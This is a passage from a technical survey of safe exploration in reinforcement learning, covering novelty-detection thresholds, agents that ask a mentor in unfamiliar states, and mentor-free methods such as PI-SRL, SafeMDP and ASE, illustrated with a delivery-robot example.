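Zollicoffer and colleagues wanted to avoid setting a threshold. They argue that tuning one requires some idea of the novelties to come, which a designer doesn't have when the changes are unforeseen. Their agent has a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will observe. At each step, the model computes a probability distribution over the agent's possible situations. It can do this from the history, the new camera image, both, or neither.

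The method measures how far each of the three poorer beliefs is from the full one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and otherwise positive. Write D_history, D_image and D_nothing for the three divergences. The agent treats its observation as familiar as long as

D_history ≤ D_nothing − D_image.

The left side of the inequality measures how surprising the new image is to a model given the history. The right side measures how much the image alone helps compared with no information. Suppose the left side is normally 2, and the divergences with the image alone and with no information are 3 and 10. Since 2 is less than 10 − 3 = 7, the agent treats the state as familiar. If lava appears and the three divergences become 6, 7 and 10, the left side exceeds 10 − 7 = 3 and the agent flags novelty. If the image misleads the model more than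 having no information would, the right side is negative and the agent always flags novelty.

In experiments with video games, simulated robots and a small grid world, the bound's false alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. An older detector called RIQN, which the researchers tuned for each environment, averaged around 30% in the video games and simulated robots. The bound detected many changes immediately, such as cars becoming invisible in the game Freeway, but it took 53 steps to detect that a boxer could use only one arm. When the researchers changed the damping in a four-legged robot's joints, the bound took 90 to 113 steps to detect it, with an AUROC of 0.51. RIQN did no better, so the change may have been hard to detect. In a pole-balancing task with reduced damping, RIQN raised the alarm after 5 steps and the bound after 20. RIQN's speed was probably not due to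 detecting the change, since its AUROC there was only 0.54 and it gave false alarms 68% of the time in the unchanged task.

Using the bound still means choosing a trade-off between false alarms and misses. Moving all its terms to one side gives an ordinary novelty score, D_history + D_image − D_nothing, with a threshold of 0. A threshold of −1 or 2 would be just as possible and would give a different trade-off. Zollicoffer and colleagues' theoretical argument for the bound assumes a correct model whose history already predicts the image perfectly. The argument doesn't consider the harm from either error, so the threshold of 0 sets the trade-off without anyone having weighed it. In the delivery robot's case, a false alarm rate of 1% was right only if a miss was about seven times as bad as a false alarm. An agent using the bound would apply the same threshold in a flat corridor and beside a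 stairwell, even though a miss could do more harm beside the stairwell.

The objection to tuning the cut-off is sound when a designer tunes it on guessed examples of novelty. But a designer can know that a fall would destroy a robot without knowing what would cause the fall. A cut-off of zero is a reasonable default if nobody has estimated the costs of the two errors. Where missing a novelty is much worse than raising a false alarm, the designer could keep the score and lower the cut-off.

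### From injected faults to unexplored places

Injecting a fault changes the world around an agent whose policy stays fixed, whereas exploration usually takes the agent somewhere new in an unchanged world. The tests therefore mainly show how well a gate detects broken sensors, worn joints or altered physics. They are weaker evidence of whether it would detect that a stairwell is unfamiliar.

One experiment by Zollicoffer and colleagues comes closer. In a small grid world with a door, they disabled the goal and counted only contact with the disabled goal as novel. By that standard, the detector was right 49% of the time, partly because it also flagged the view from the far side of the door, which the agent had little reason to look at during training. After they trained the agent from both sides, accuracy rose to 91%. If the detector were used to gate exploration, the alarms at the door would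 count as correct, because the agent had hardly any experience there. False alarm rates therefore do not simply carry over between tests for changes in the world and tests for gaps in experience.

Two of the benchmark's faults partly resemble exploration. A stuck engine takes the lander to places it would not normally reach, and the best detector caught 95% of those steps only at a false alarm rate of 51%. An exploring agent also tends to leave familiar ground gradually, and the fault that grew gradually took almost the whole flight to set off an alarm. These are only analogies, because the faults change the physics and a robot entering a new corridor does not.

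Some of the best results also depend on episodes that resemble each other. ACTI compares each score with the normal score for that step of an episode, which shortened its delay by about 16 steps at medium severity. A robot wandering through a building has no such normal score, because its 300th step can differ widely from one episode to the next. The detectors in these tests also learn once from normal episodes and then stay fixed, whereas an exploring agent keeps adding to its record, so more states count as familiar over time.

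Finally, the error rates don't measure harm. OOD-RL-Bench counts a missed step the same whether the lander is drifting high above the ground or about to hit it. The detectors score each flight only after it has ended, so their alarms never stop the craft.

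## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

An agent that stops when a gate closes learns nothing about the state it is in. If it asks a mentor instead, it can reuse the answer, so it can ask less often as its record of answers grows. Theorists have proved that such agents can do almost as well as their mentors, even where mistakes are irreparable. The proofs assume a mentor who always answers and a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar states. In experiments, agents have often asked at the wrong moments.

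### Learning that forbids wrong answers

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a kind of learner that may decline to answer but may not be wrong. Researchers call it a KWIK learner, after the paper's title. An adversary may choose the inputs, and each round goes as follows:

1. The learner receives an input and either predicts the output or replies "I don't know".
2. A prediction must lie within a set distance of the truth. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a set limit δ.
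3. After "I don't know", the learner observes the output, possibly with some noise. The total number of these replies must stay below a fixed bound.

For a gated agent, this means that harmful misses are forbidden and false alarms are rationed.

One of the paper's examples is a bar with regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorises them may have to reply "I don't know" to each. A better learner lists the 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, and answers only when all the remaining pairs agree. Every "I don't know" eliminates at least one pair, so it needs at most 89. It can be certain about a group it has never seen because it relies on agreement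 among the remaining pairs, not on resemblance to past groups.

Noise increases the number of observations needed to be confident. To estimate the chance that a door is locked to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, the paper's method needs 185 observations, and to get within 0.01 it needs 18,445. R-max uses a similar count to decide when a state-action pair is known. Li and colleagues devised their framework to identify what a learning method must do to work inside such an algorithm.

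For some problems, forbidding mistakes rather than limiting them forces a learner to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a passage is safe only if it meets every condition in an unknown subset of 40 conditions. A learner that is allowed mistakes can guess "unsafe" whenever it is unsure, and will make at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner, which is not allowed any, may have to say "I don't know" about a million times. Its accuracy guarantee also holds only if the true rule is among those it considers.

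### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that assigns a probability to each of many models of the world, and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a share β of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case value across those models.
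3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor's value exceeds the plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent learns to favour the action worth 1.

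The safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of one particular model. This model matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before E can count against this model without also counting against the true one. If β is high enough to keep it under consideration, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks. With w = 0.001, a β of 0.99999 limits the probability to 1%.

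The delivery robot could therefore avoid driving off the landing even if nobody had told it about stairs. But the theorem also covers harmless unprecedented events, such as the robot's first delivery to a new office. A sufficiently pessimistic robot would leave that delivery to the mentor, because it avoids misses by treating everything new as a possible disaster.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models, that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that a program can check for E within fixed limits on time and memory. They do not bound how many questions the agent asks in a given period. The calculation is also intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

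### An adviser who is merely sane

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) derived explicit rates by assuming finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the adviser. The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state must have at least a small chance of taking a best action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that a related earlier result had a stronger requirement, that the best action always be the adviser's most likely one.

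The agent draws a hypothesis at random and plans as if it were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it has not discarded. If so, the action must be safe, because the adviser never enters traps. If any of these hypotheses rules the action out, the agent lets the adviser decide. The agent also discards hypotheses that have become too improbable. It can therefore learn only from what the adviser might do, so the adviser must sometimes act well. For example, the robot will never use the side corridor if the technician never would.

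Kosoy's agent discounts future rewards, which gives its run an effective length H. Its regret grows roughly as H^(3/4) and its requests for help as H^(1/4), so for H = 10,000 it would have a regret of about 1,000 and make only about 10 requests. But the worst-case regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so having 100 hypotheses multiplies the bound by 1,000. The effective length must then exceed a trillion steps before the bound falls below the total reward available.

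### Why asking too rarely fails

Plaut and colleagues' agent relies on local generalization instead of a list of hypotheses about the world. This is the assumption that reusing the mentor's advice from a nearby state increases the risk of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states. They also allow infinitely many states, since a robot with a camera never receives exactly the same image twice.

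This assumption is not enough by itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* considers agents that ask for help on a share of steps that shrinks to zero as runs get longer. For any such agent, there are environments where the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe but the agent's chance of avoiding it also shrinks to zero.

Suppose each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The proof divides the states into sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is safe and which is slightly risky. The risk of the risky action is zero at the edges of a section and highest in the middle, so it never jumps, and local generalization holds. The agent learns nothing about one section from the mentor's answer in another.

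With 10,000 steps, 100 sections, L = 1 and ten questions, at least 90 sections remain without an answer. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time, so it takes about 4,500 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of 0.25%, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000.

With 10,000 sections, local generalization would limit each wrong action to a hundredth of that risk, and the agent would survive with a probability of about 88%. The construction requires far more sections than questions but far fewer sections than steps, which is possible whenever questions are a vanishing share of steps.

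The agent fails here because the safe action can switch any number of times. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of states on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "turn back on any slope above some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no limit would turn the robot back on a gentle slope and send it up a steeper one. They also assume that the environment cannot concentrate its choice of states too narrowly. If an adversary picks each state freely, the class must satisfy a stricter condition.

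### A default policy that needs support

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm combines a default policy with a test of familiarity. At every step:

1. The default policy proposes an action, based on a weighted vote among candidate policies.
2. The agent finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance is above the threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and records it.
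4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. With a small fixed probability, it also asks the mentor in order to check the default policy, and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagreed with the answer.

Suppose the threshold is 1 metre and the default policy proposes driving straight on at the stair landing. The nearest place where the technician chose to drive straight on is 3 metres back, so the robot asks. If the policy proposes turning round, and the technician once turned round half a metre away, the robot turns without asking.

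The agent makes random checks because it receives feedback only when it asks. If it mistakenly considered a state familiar and never asked about it again, nothing would correct the default policy there.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) measured the effect of leaving such errors uncorrected in a system that refers some of a language model's answers to experts. One version used its average estimate of the model's accuracy. If early results for a group of answers overstated that accuracy, it stopped referring the group and so never corrected the estimate. In 100 runs on one set of mathematics problems, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. Across nine tests, runs that referred fewer answers had more regret, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. Another version kept referring answers until even a cautious estimate of accuracy was high enough, and its results did not vary in this way. Misses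 last when feedback comes only from asking, whereas false alarms last for a restrained robot that learns by driving.

### How the threshold trades harm against questions

When the agent relies on advice from a state at most ε away, a mistake adds at most L·ε to the risk of catastrophe. The number of questions about unfamiliar states grows as 1/εⁿ, where n is the state's number of dimensions, because the agent has to cover the space with answers no more than about ε apart. Halving ε halves the limit on the risk added by each mistake, but it doubles the number of these questions in one dimension and multiplies it by 32 in five.

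Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) for a run of T steps. The table gives the results for T = 10,000 and L = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Threshold ε | Questions about unfamiliar states, 1/εⁿ | Random checks | Bound on added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 460 | 2,150 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 2,150 | 4,600 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 6,450 | 8,000 | 0.80 |

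The two kinds of question total about 1,100 in one dimension and 6,800 in five, mostly random checks. In 20 dimensions the total exceeds the run's 10,000 steps, so under this estimate the agent could ask at every step. The last column multiplies the number of mistakes by the harm of each. In one dimension, 1,000 checks train the default policy well enough to leave about 10 mistakes, each adding at most 0.01 to the risk. In five dimensions there are about two mistakes, but each can add 0.22.

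Longer runs improve both figures, but very slowly when there are many dimensions. A run needs 10,000 steps in one dimension, and a trillion in five, for the random checks to fall to a tenth of all steps. At one step per second, a trillion steps take about 32,000 years. Camera images have thousands of dimensions unless the designer can compress them into a few that matter. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start so that it does not have to ask questions across the whole space.

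### When actions have lasting consequences

The bound on added risk compares the agent with the mentor in the states that the agent reaches. It does not directly count the rewards lost when a mistake leads the agent to worse states. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to environments where actions affect later states and may be irreversible. Local generalization now also applies to transitions between states, so if the agent reuses advice from a state at distance ε, its next-state probabilities differ by at most L·ε from those under the mentor's own choice.

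They split the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from acting worse than the mentor in those states. Let R be the bound on added risk. Over the whole run, mistakes shift a total of at most R of the probability away from the mentor's path. Leaving that path might trap the agent for the rest of the run, at a loss of at most T. Adding the loss from worse actions gives a total regret of at most (T + 1)·R.

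With R = 0.1, the agent loses at most about 1,000 in reward over 10,000 steps. R shrinks as T grows, so the average regret approaches zero. If R stayed at 0.1, the bound would allow the agent to lose a tenth of the available reward however long the run. The mentor also resolves the Heaven or Hell problem, since the agent can ask before its first choice.

The extension works because the agent never observes the payoffs, so it behaves the same way however catastrophe is defined. The bound on R therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization, and Plaut and colleagues can choose one that represents ending up in states the mentor would have avoided.

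### Do agents ask at the right moment?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave a mentor to the CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right-hand wall and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. The mentor was another agent that had trained with the coin in random places. Five rules for when to ask the mentor used the agent's uncertainty about which action to take. Two others applied a novelty detector, Deep SVDD, to either the image or the agent's internal features.

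In tests on 1,000 levels, all seven rules did better than never asking. But with the five rules based on action uncertainty, the agent rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin. It mostly asked at the wall, after it had made the mistake. Asking at random moments worked better than those five rules and about as well as the novelty detector.

To find out why, the researchers trained two more rules directly on the test levels, which a designer could not normally do. A rule that received the raw image made the agent ask the mentor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A rule that received only the agent's internal features made it ask on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The features apparently contained no information about the coin, because the agent had never needed it to succeed in training. A detector that uses such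 features will miss a misplaced coin at any reasonable threshold.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a broader comparison, YRC-Bench, of 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and tasks for a robot arm. The agent never meets the expert during training, and the score subtracts a penalty for each step on which the expert is in control. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate tuned in simulation, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Rules based on the agent's confidence in its actions did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. The methods left much room for improvement, since policies for when to ask that were trained on the test environments themselves did substantially better in 10 environments.

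These results are a reason for caution about Deep SVDD, but they do not show that asking at random would make a good safety gate. The benchmark measures reward minus the cost of help, and in many of its tasks help may be useful at any of a large number of time steps. A robot at the top of a staircase needs help at one particular time step, and if it asks on a random 20% of time steps, it has an 80% chance of not asking at that one.

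*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach language-model agents when to ask a person for help. After training on 120 tasks, the agents improved on new tasks in both precision (the share of their questions that were warranted) and recall (the share of warranted questions that they asked), so both kinds of error fell. Agents trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software engineering, and vice versa. The paper concludes that the agents had learned to recognise uncertainty they could not resolve alone.

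### If the distance is wrong

Plaut and colleagues' agent must measure distances between states perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they call a major open problem.

If the detector reports twice the true distance, the agent is as safe as before but asks up to 2ⁿ times as many questions about unfamiliar states, or 32 times as many in five dimensions. If it reports half the true distance, the agent relies on advice from up to 2ε away, and the limit on the harm of a mistake doubles. In many dimensions, understating distances by a constant factor therefore increases risk much less than overstating them can increase the number of questions.

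The guarantee doesn't apply if the agent's internal features completely leave out whatever makes an action fatal. The measured distance is then close to zero while the risk can be anything up to 1, and no finite L covers this case. For example, two CoinRun levels that differ only in the position of the coin may have almost identical features.

### A mentor who is safe and available

All of these guarantees depend on how the mentor behaves. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe. A human mentor may also be least reliable in the states the robot asks about, if those states are new to the mentor too. *When and What to Teach* (2026) notes that earlier methods, such as SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, use signals about the current state to decide when to ask. Its agent for web tasks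 also uses past outcomes to estimate whether the teacher could solve the problem.

It also matters whether the mentor chooses actions or only supervises them. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may not recognise a dangerous series of actions, even one the supervisor would never carry out. Asking a technician "what would you do here?" is therefore safer than asking "may I go on?"

The theorems also assume that the mentor answers every question immediately. If the robot asks 1,100 questions in a run of 10,000 steps and the technician takes three minutes to answer each one, the run needs 55 hours of help for less than three hours of driving. Practical systems therefore limit the number of requests. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, sets a fixed budget for all of training.

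If an agent can ask for help only a limited number of times, early false alarms can cause later misses. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a pilot in which agents could consult a language model a limited number of times. They used almost all their calls before the environment changed and had only 1.0 to 1.6 left on average to deal with the change. The pilot was meant to compare ways of discarding outdated advice, but too few calls remained to distinguish between them. A designer could reserve some calls for later, but the agent would then make more decisions without help early on. Requests may also arrive all at once, as Waymo's confirmation requests did during the San Francisco power cut.

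### When false alarms wear out the mentor

A person who receives many needless requests may also stop paying attention. Danesh and colleagues warn that frequent questions could burden human operators, but they used simulated experts, which could not get tired. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where the problem is called alarm fatigue. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work and found that the nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when more of the alarms in the previous two hours had required no action. The study was observational, so busier shifts may explain part of the delay.

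A low threshold loses its advantage if the technician ignores too many alarms. With a threshold of −0.16, the delivery robot's detector misses 1.6% of novel states but halts the robot about 5,600 times in familiar ones over 10,000 steps. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts the false alarms to about 1,600 but increases the misses to 16%. Suppose the technician considers every request carefully at the higher threshold, but at the lower one dismisses some without looking. If the technician dismisses more than about 15% of the correct alarms, the robot acts unguided in more novel states with the low threshold than with the high one.

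A careless answer can also do harm long after the technician gives it, because the robot records each answer and reuses it nearby. Nothing happens if a tired technician tells it to drive straight on at a harmless junction, but if the technician says the same near the landing and the robot happens to stop in time, driving straight on there is now recorded as approved. On later trips the distance to that entry is close to zero, so the gate stays open, and only a random check would give the technician another chance to object.

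## Exploring safely without a mentor

Without a mentor to ask, a gated agent needs another way to handle unfamiliar states. Some designers give it a simple controller that takes over when the gate closes. Others let it enter a new state only after it has inferred from states already considered safe that the new one is safe too. Both approaches replace the mentor with an assumption about safety, and experimenters have rarely tested that assumption separately from the agent's overall performance.

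### A boundary the length of one step

García and Fernández tested the PI-SRL algorithm on parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and a business simulation. The algorithm relies on a controller that performs the task safely but poorly. They set θ, the greatest distance at which a state still counts as known, to the average distance between consecutive states when this controller runs. If the controller moves the delivery robot half a metre per step, θ is 0.5 metres.

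This rule depends on how fast the robot moves, not on what lies ahead. Suppose the robot's record ends 0.4 metres before the edge of the stairs. The edge then counts as known, so the robot repeats its last recorded action and drives on. García and Fernández warn that a wrong θ can make the robot treat an unknown state as known and lead to damage.

The agent first learns to imitate the controller. It starts with an empty record, so the controller takes every action. As the record grows, the agent needs the controller less. In the parking task, the agent took over almost completely after 40 to 50 trials without hitting anything.

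The threshold was essential in the helicopter task. In an informal test, García and Fernández stored all 600,000 steps from 100 of the controller's flights and had the agent always copy the action from the nearest one, however distant. The helicopter kept crashing because small copying errors added up and took it to states the record did not cover, where the nearest recorded action was wrong. With the threshold, the agent needed at most about 50,000 recorded steps to hover without crashing.

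In the second stage, the agent adds random noise of width σ to its recorded actions to look for improvements. García and Fernández suggest starting with a tiny σ and raising it until the policy is good or the damage is high. This procedure can find the limit of safe noise only by exceeding it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real helicopter.

### What more noise gained

In all four tasks, the setting with the highest reward also caused failures. In the parking task, the controller earned 4.75 per trial. With σ = 0.0009, the agent never hit anything in 500 trials, but it hardly improved on the controller. With σ = 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of an obstacle and averaged about 6.1 per trial, but it collided in an average of 78.8 of the 500 trials. With σ = 0.9, collisions increased and reward fell.

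The helicopter task shows that an agent can improve without failing. The controller's average reward was about −78,000 per flight. With σ = 0.0009, the agent averaged about −36,000 and did not crash in ten runs of 5,000 flights. With σ = 0.009, it averaged about −15,000 but crashed a few times. An evolutionary method that had won a competition on this task did slightly better, at about −14,000, but crashed significantly more often.

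In the business simulation, an agent goes bankrupt if it loses more than 10% of its net assets. The agent avoided bankruptcy at σ = 9 but not at σ = 90, where it earned the most.

The risk of failure also fell during learning. In the pole-balancing runs with the highest reward, 126 failures occurred in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the remaining 8,000. At first, some known states were close to the point where the pole falls, so a little noise could cause a failure. The agent gradually replaced those states with ones where the pole was nearly upright, which left more room for error.

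These counts measure crashes, and not every crash is due to a miss. A crash can result from noise in a state that the agent correctly recognised, from a novel state that it treated as known, or from a controller that could not prevent the accident even though the gate was closed. García and Fernández do not separate these causes.

In another experiment, which resembles the waxed floor, the researchers tripled the random error in the car's steering, from 0.1 to 0.3, and set σ to zero. The policy had never hit anything at σ = 0.0009 with the old steering, but now it kept hitting the wall. The gate could not detect the change in steering because the car's state includes only its position and angle. It could only detect that the change had taken the car somewhere unfamiliar.

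### A controller that takes over too late

Calling the controller in PI-SRL a "fallback" suggests more safety than García and Fernández assume. They assume that it performs the task safely from the start, but in the unknown states reached by exploration, they require only that its actions be safer than random ones. For example, a controller that has always kept a helicopter level may never have had to recover from a steep dive.

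García and Fernández describe this problem in their 2019 sequel, *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. PI-SRL treats the risk as zero up to a distance θ from the known states and as maximal beyond it. If the helicopter is already about to crash when it crosses θ, handing control to the controller only postpones the crash. In the new version, the risk rises gradually with distance from the known states, and the controller is more likely to take over as the risk rises.

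Suppose this probability grows in proportion to distance and reaches 1 at θ = 0.5 metres. At 0.25 metres, the old rule would never hand over control, while the new one does so on half of the steps. After four steps at that distance, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the controller has not yet intervened. In the helicopter and business tasks, this approach avoided all failures without reducing the final policy's performance.

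When the controller intervenes earlier, it also takes over in many states that the agent could have handled. Earlier intervention helps only if the controller can still recover from the states where it takes over, so designers would do better to base the boundary on where the controller works than on the length of a step.

### Proving a state safe before entering it

SafeMDP, the algorithm from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, needs no controller. It starts with a small set of states known to be safe and expands it. Every state s has a safety score r(s), which the agent does not know in advance and which must stay at or above a limit h. The score can change by at most L per unit of distance. The agent may enter a new state only if it passes three checks:

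- The state is safe. For some trusted state s′, the lowest plausible score of s′ minus L times the distance between the two states is at least h.
- The agent can reach the state in one step from a trusted state.
- The agent can get back to the trusted states by a route on which every state passes the safety check.

A small grid shows how the checks interact. The numbers are the true safety scores, h is 0 and L is 1 per move. To keep the example simple, the robot measures a cell's score without error when it arrives.

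| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 (start) | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 (stairs) |
| **B** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The robot's map shows which cells are connected, but not the stairs. Every connection works in both directions except the door between A1 and B1, which the robot can push open from A1 but cannot pull open from B1.

1. The robot measures a score of 1 in A1. A neighbouring cell must therefore score at least 1 − 1 = 0, so A2 and B1 are safe. The robot can return from A2. The only way out of B1 leads through B2, which is two moves from A1 and could score as low as −1. The robot therefore trusts A2 but stays out of B1.
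2. It measures 1 in A2, so A3 and B2 are safe, and it can return from both. The way out of B1 now leads through a safe cell, so the robot can trust B1 as well.
3. It measures 0.2 in A3. The next cell could score −0.8, so the robot stays out of A4 and never reaches the stairs.
4. It measures 0.6 in B2. By the same calculation B3 could score −0.4, so the robot stays out, although B3 is in fact safe. Measuring B1 adds nothing, and exploration ends.

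B3 and B4 stay closed permanently. The cells really are new to the robot, so closing them is not strictly a false alarm, but it is just as needlessly cautious. The opposite error occurs if the designer underestimates L. With L = 0.5, the score of 1 in A2 would make A4, two moves away, look safe, because 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The map shows a way back from A4, so the robot would pass all three checks and drive onto the stairs.

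### Less caution than the theorem requires

In practice the measurements are noisy, so SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates every state's score and the uncertainty of each estimate. The lowest plausible score is the estimate minus √β standard deviations. If the designer chooses a large enough β and the assumptions hold, the agent stays above the limit throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. Within a finite number of measurements, it also finds every state that it could have proved safe to a chosen accuracy.

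The required β is very large because it includes the term 300·γ·ln³(t/δ), where t is the number of measurements and γ reflects how much the agent can learn about the scores from them. With δ = 5%, t = 525 and γ as low as 1, √β is about 490 standard deviations, which would make the agent so cautious that it would hardly leave its starting point.

For their test on a map of Mars, the researchers therefore fixed β at 2, so √β was about 1.4. With this value, a step that only just passes the safety check has about an 8% chance of being steeper than the limit, if the statistical model is right. The researchers also reduced the danger by setting the limit at 25 degrees, though the rover could climb slopes of 30.

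On a map of 120 by 70 metres, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe step. Versions that left out parts of the method did worse. A rover that moved at random attempted an unsafe step. One that made the safety checks but did not look for measurements that could open up new ground stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The less cautious setting worked on this map, but the result does not show how often it would fail on others. The researchers also tuned the model's settings for both safety and satisfactory exploration, which a designer could not do by trial and error on a real planet.

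### Practising where a fall does no harm

SafeMDP assumes that an action always has the same, known result. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) drop that assumption in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*. They compare their approach to the way a tightrope walker practises on a wire a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers.

Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) starts with a safe set of state-action pairs and a list of analogies. An analogy matches the possible outcomes of one state-action pair with those of another and sets a limit Δ on the total difference between their probabilities. Suppose the robot has driven forward many times in a wide corridor and slipped sideways on 10% of the moves. If a narrow bridge is analogous with Δ = 0.02, the robot can infer, without driving onto the bridge, that the chance of slipping there is between 8% and 12%.

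To explore safely, the agent also has to know which outcomes are impossible. Roderick and colleagues assume that every outcome that can happen has a probability of at least τ, and that the agent knows τ. If the evidence puts an outcome's probability below τ, the outcome must be impossible. With τ = 0.1, an outcome that can happen has at most about a 1 in 200 chance of never appearing in 50 attempts. But if a floor gives way on one crossing in 100, the assumption is false, and there is a 60% chance that the agent could cross 50 times without the floor giving way.

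ASE adds an action to the safe set only if every possible outcome leads to a state from which the agent can return. To avoid exploring everything, the agent first plans the route it would take if all uncertain outcomes were favourable. If part of that route is not yet known to be safe, the agent tries only the analogous actions that could show whether it is.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and that its policy is worse than the best safe one on only a limited number of steps. They point out that a guarantee for each separate step would be much weaker, because small risks add up over a long run.

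They tested ASE in a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and in a simple platform game, and counted how often each agent entered a dangerous state:

| Method | Islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| Optimistic exploration guided towards the goal | 85 | 83 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |

The figures are averages, and all the methods had access to the analogies. On the islands, R-max did worst because it tries every unknown action until it has enough data. Restricting R-max and ε-greedy to ASE's safe set also brought their counts to zero, but they took far more suboptimal steps than ASE.

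The zeros depend on correct analogies. In the platform game, the researchers treated two positions as analogous if they were on the same type of surface, such as ice or concrete, and differed only in horizontal position. If a waxed patch looked like ordinary concrete, the agent would treat the two as analogous, and the proof would no longer apply. The experiments included no wrong analogies, so they do not measure how much harm one would do.

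### Abstaining far away and testing nearby

Liaw and Plaut's agent has no map and no analogies, only a policy that works in the most familiar situation and the option to abstain for a reward of zero. Their impossibility results rule out ignoring distance altogether, so their algorithm combines a distance limit with learning inside it:

1. The agent always abstains when the input is further than about ln T from the most familiar one, where T is the planned number of rounds.
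2. It divides the region inside this limit into small cells of width w = T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the input.
3. In each cell, it keeps committing until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful. From then on, it always abstains in that cell.

The evidence is sufficient when

μ̂ + g(k) + L·√n·w < 0,

where μ̂ is the average reward from k attempts in the cell. The term g(k) allows for random noise and shrinks as 1/√k. The last term allows for differences within the cell, where the reward can change by at most L per unit of distance.

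Suppose the input is a single number x, the true reward is 1 − |x|, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and T is 500,000. The agent considers inputs up to about 13.1 and divides them into roughly 2,100 cells. With the usual constant in g(k), and if the average reward matches its true value, the agent needs 7 attempts to rule out the cell at x = 5, losing 4 each time. It needs 448 attempts at x = 1.5, where it loses only 0.5 each time. The algorithm therefore detects severe harm in far fewer attempts than mild harm.

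About 1,900 of those cells are harmful, and the agent commits at least once in each one it encounters. If the stair landing were in one of them, the robot would drive off it at least once. The model excludes this case because the reward cannot drop suddenly from one place to the next. A single attempt inside the limit can therefore lose at most about L·ln T.

The distance limit for Liaw and Plaut's agent also grows with the length of the run, from 6.9 for 1,000 rounds to 13.8 for a million. This agent can make up for any loss if the run is long enough. Plaut and colleagues' agent with a mentor may make irreparable mistakes, so it becomes stricter in longer runs.

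### What caution costs

Liaw and Plaut prove that, apart from a constant factor, the agent's expected regret is at most

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards.

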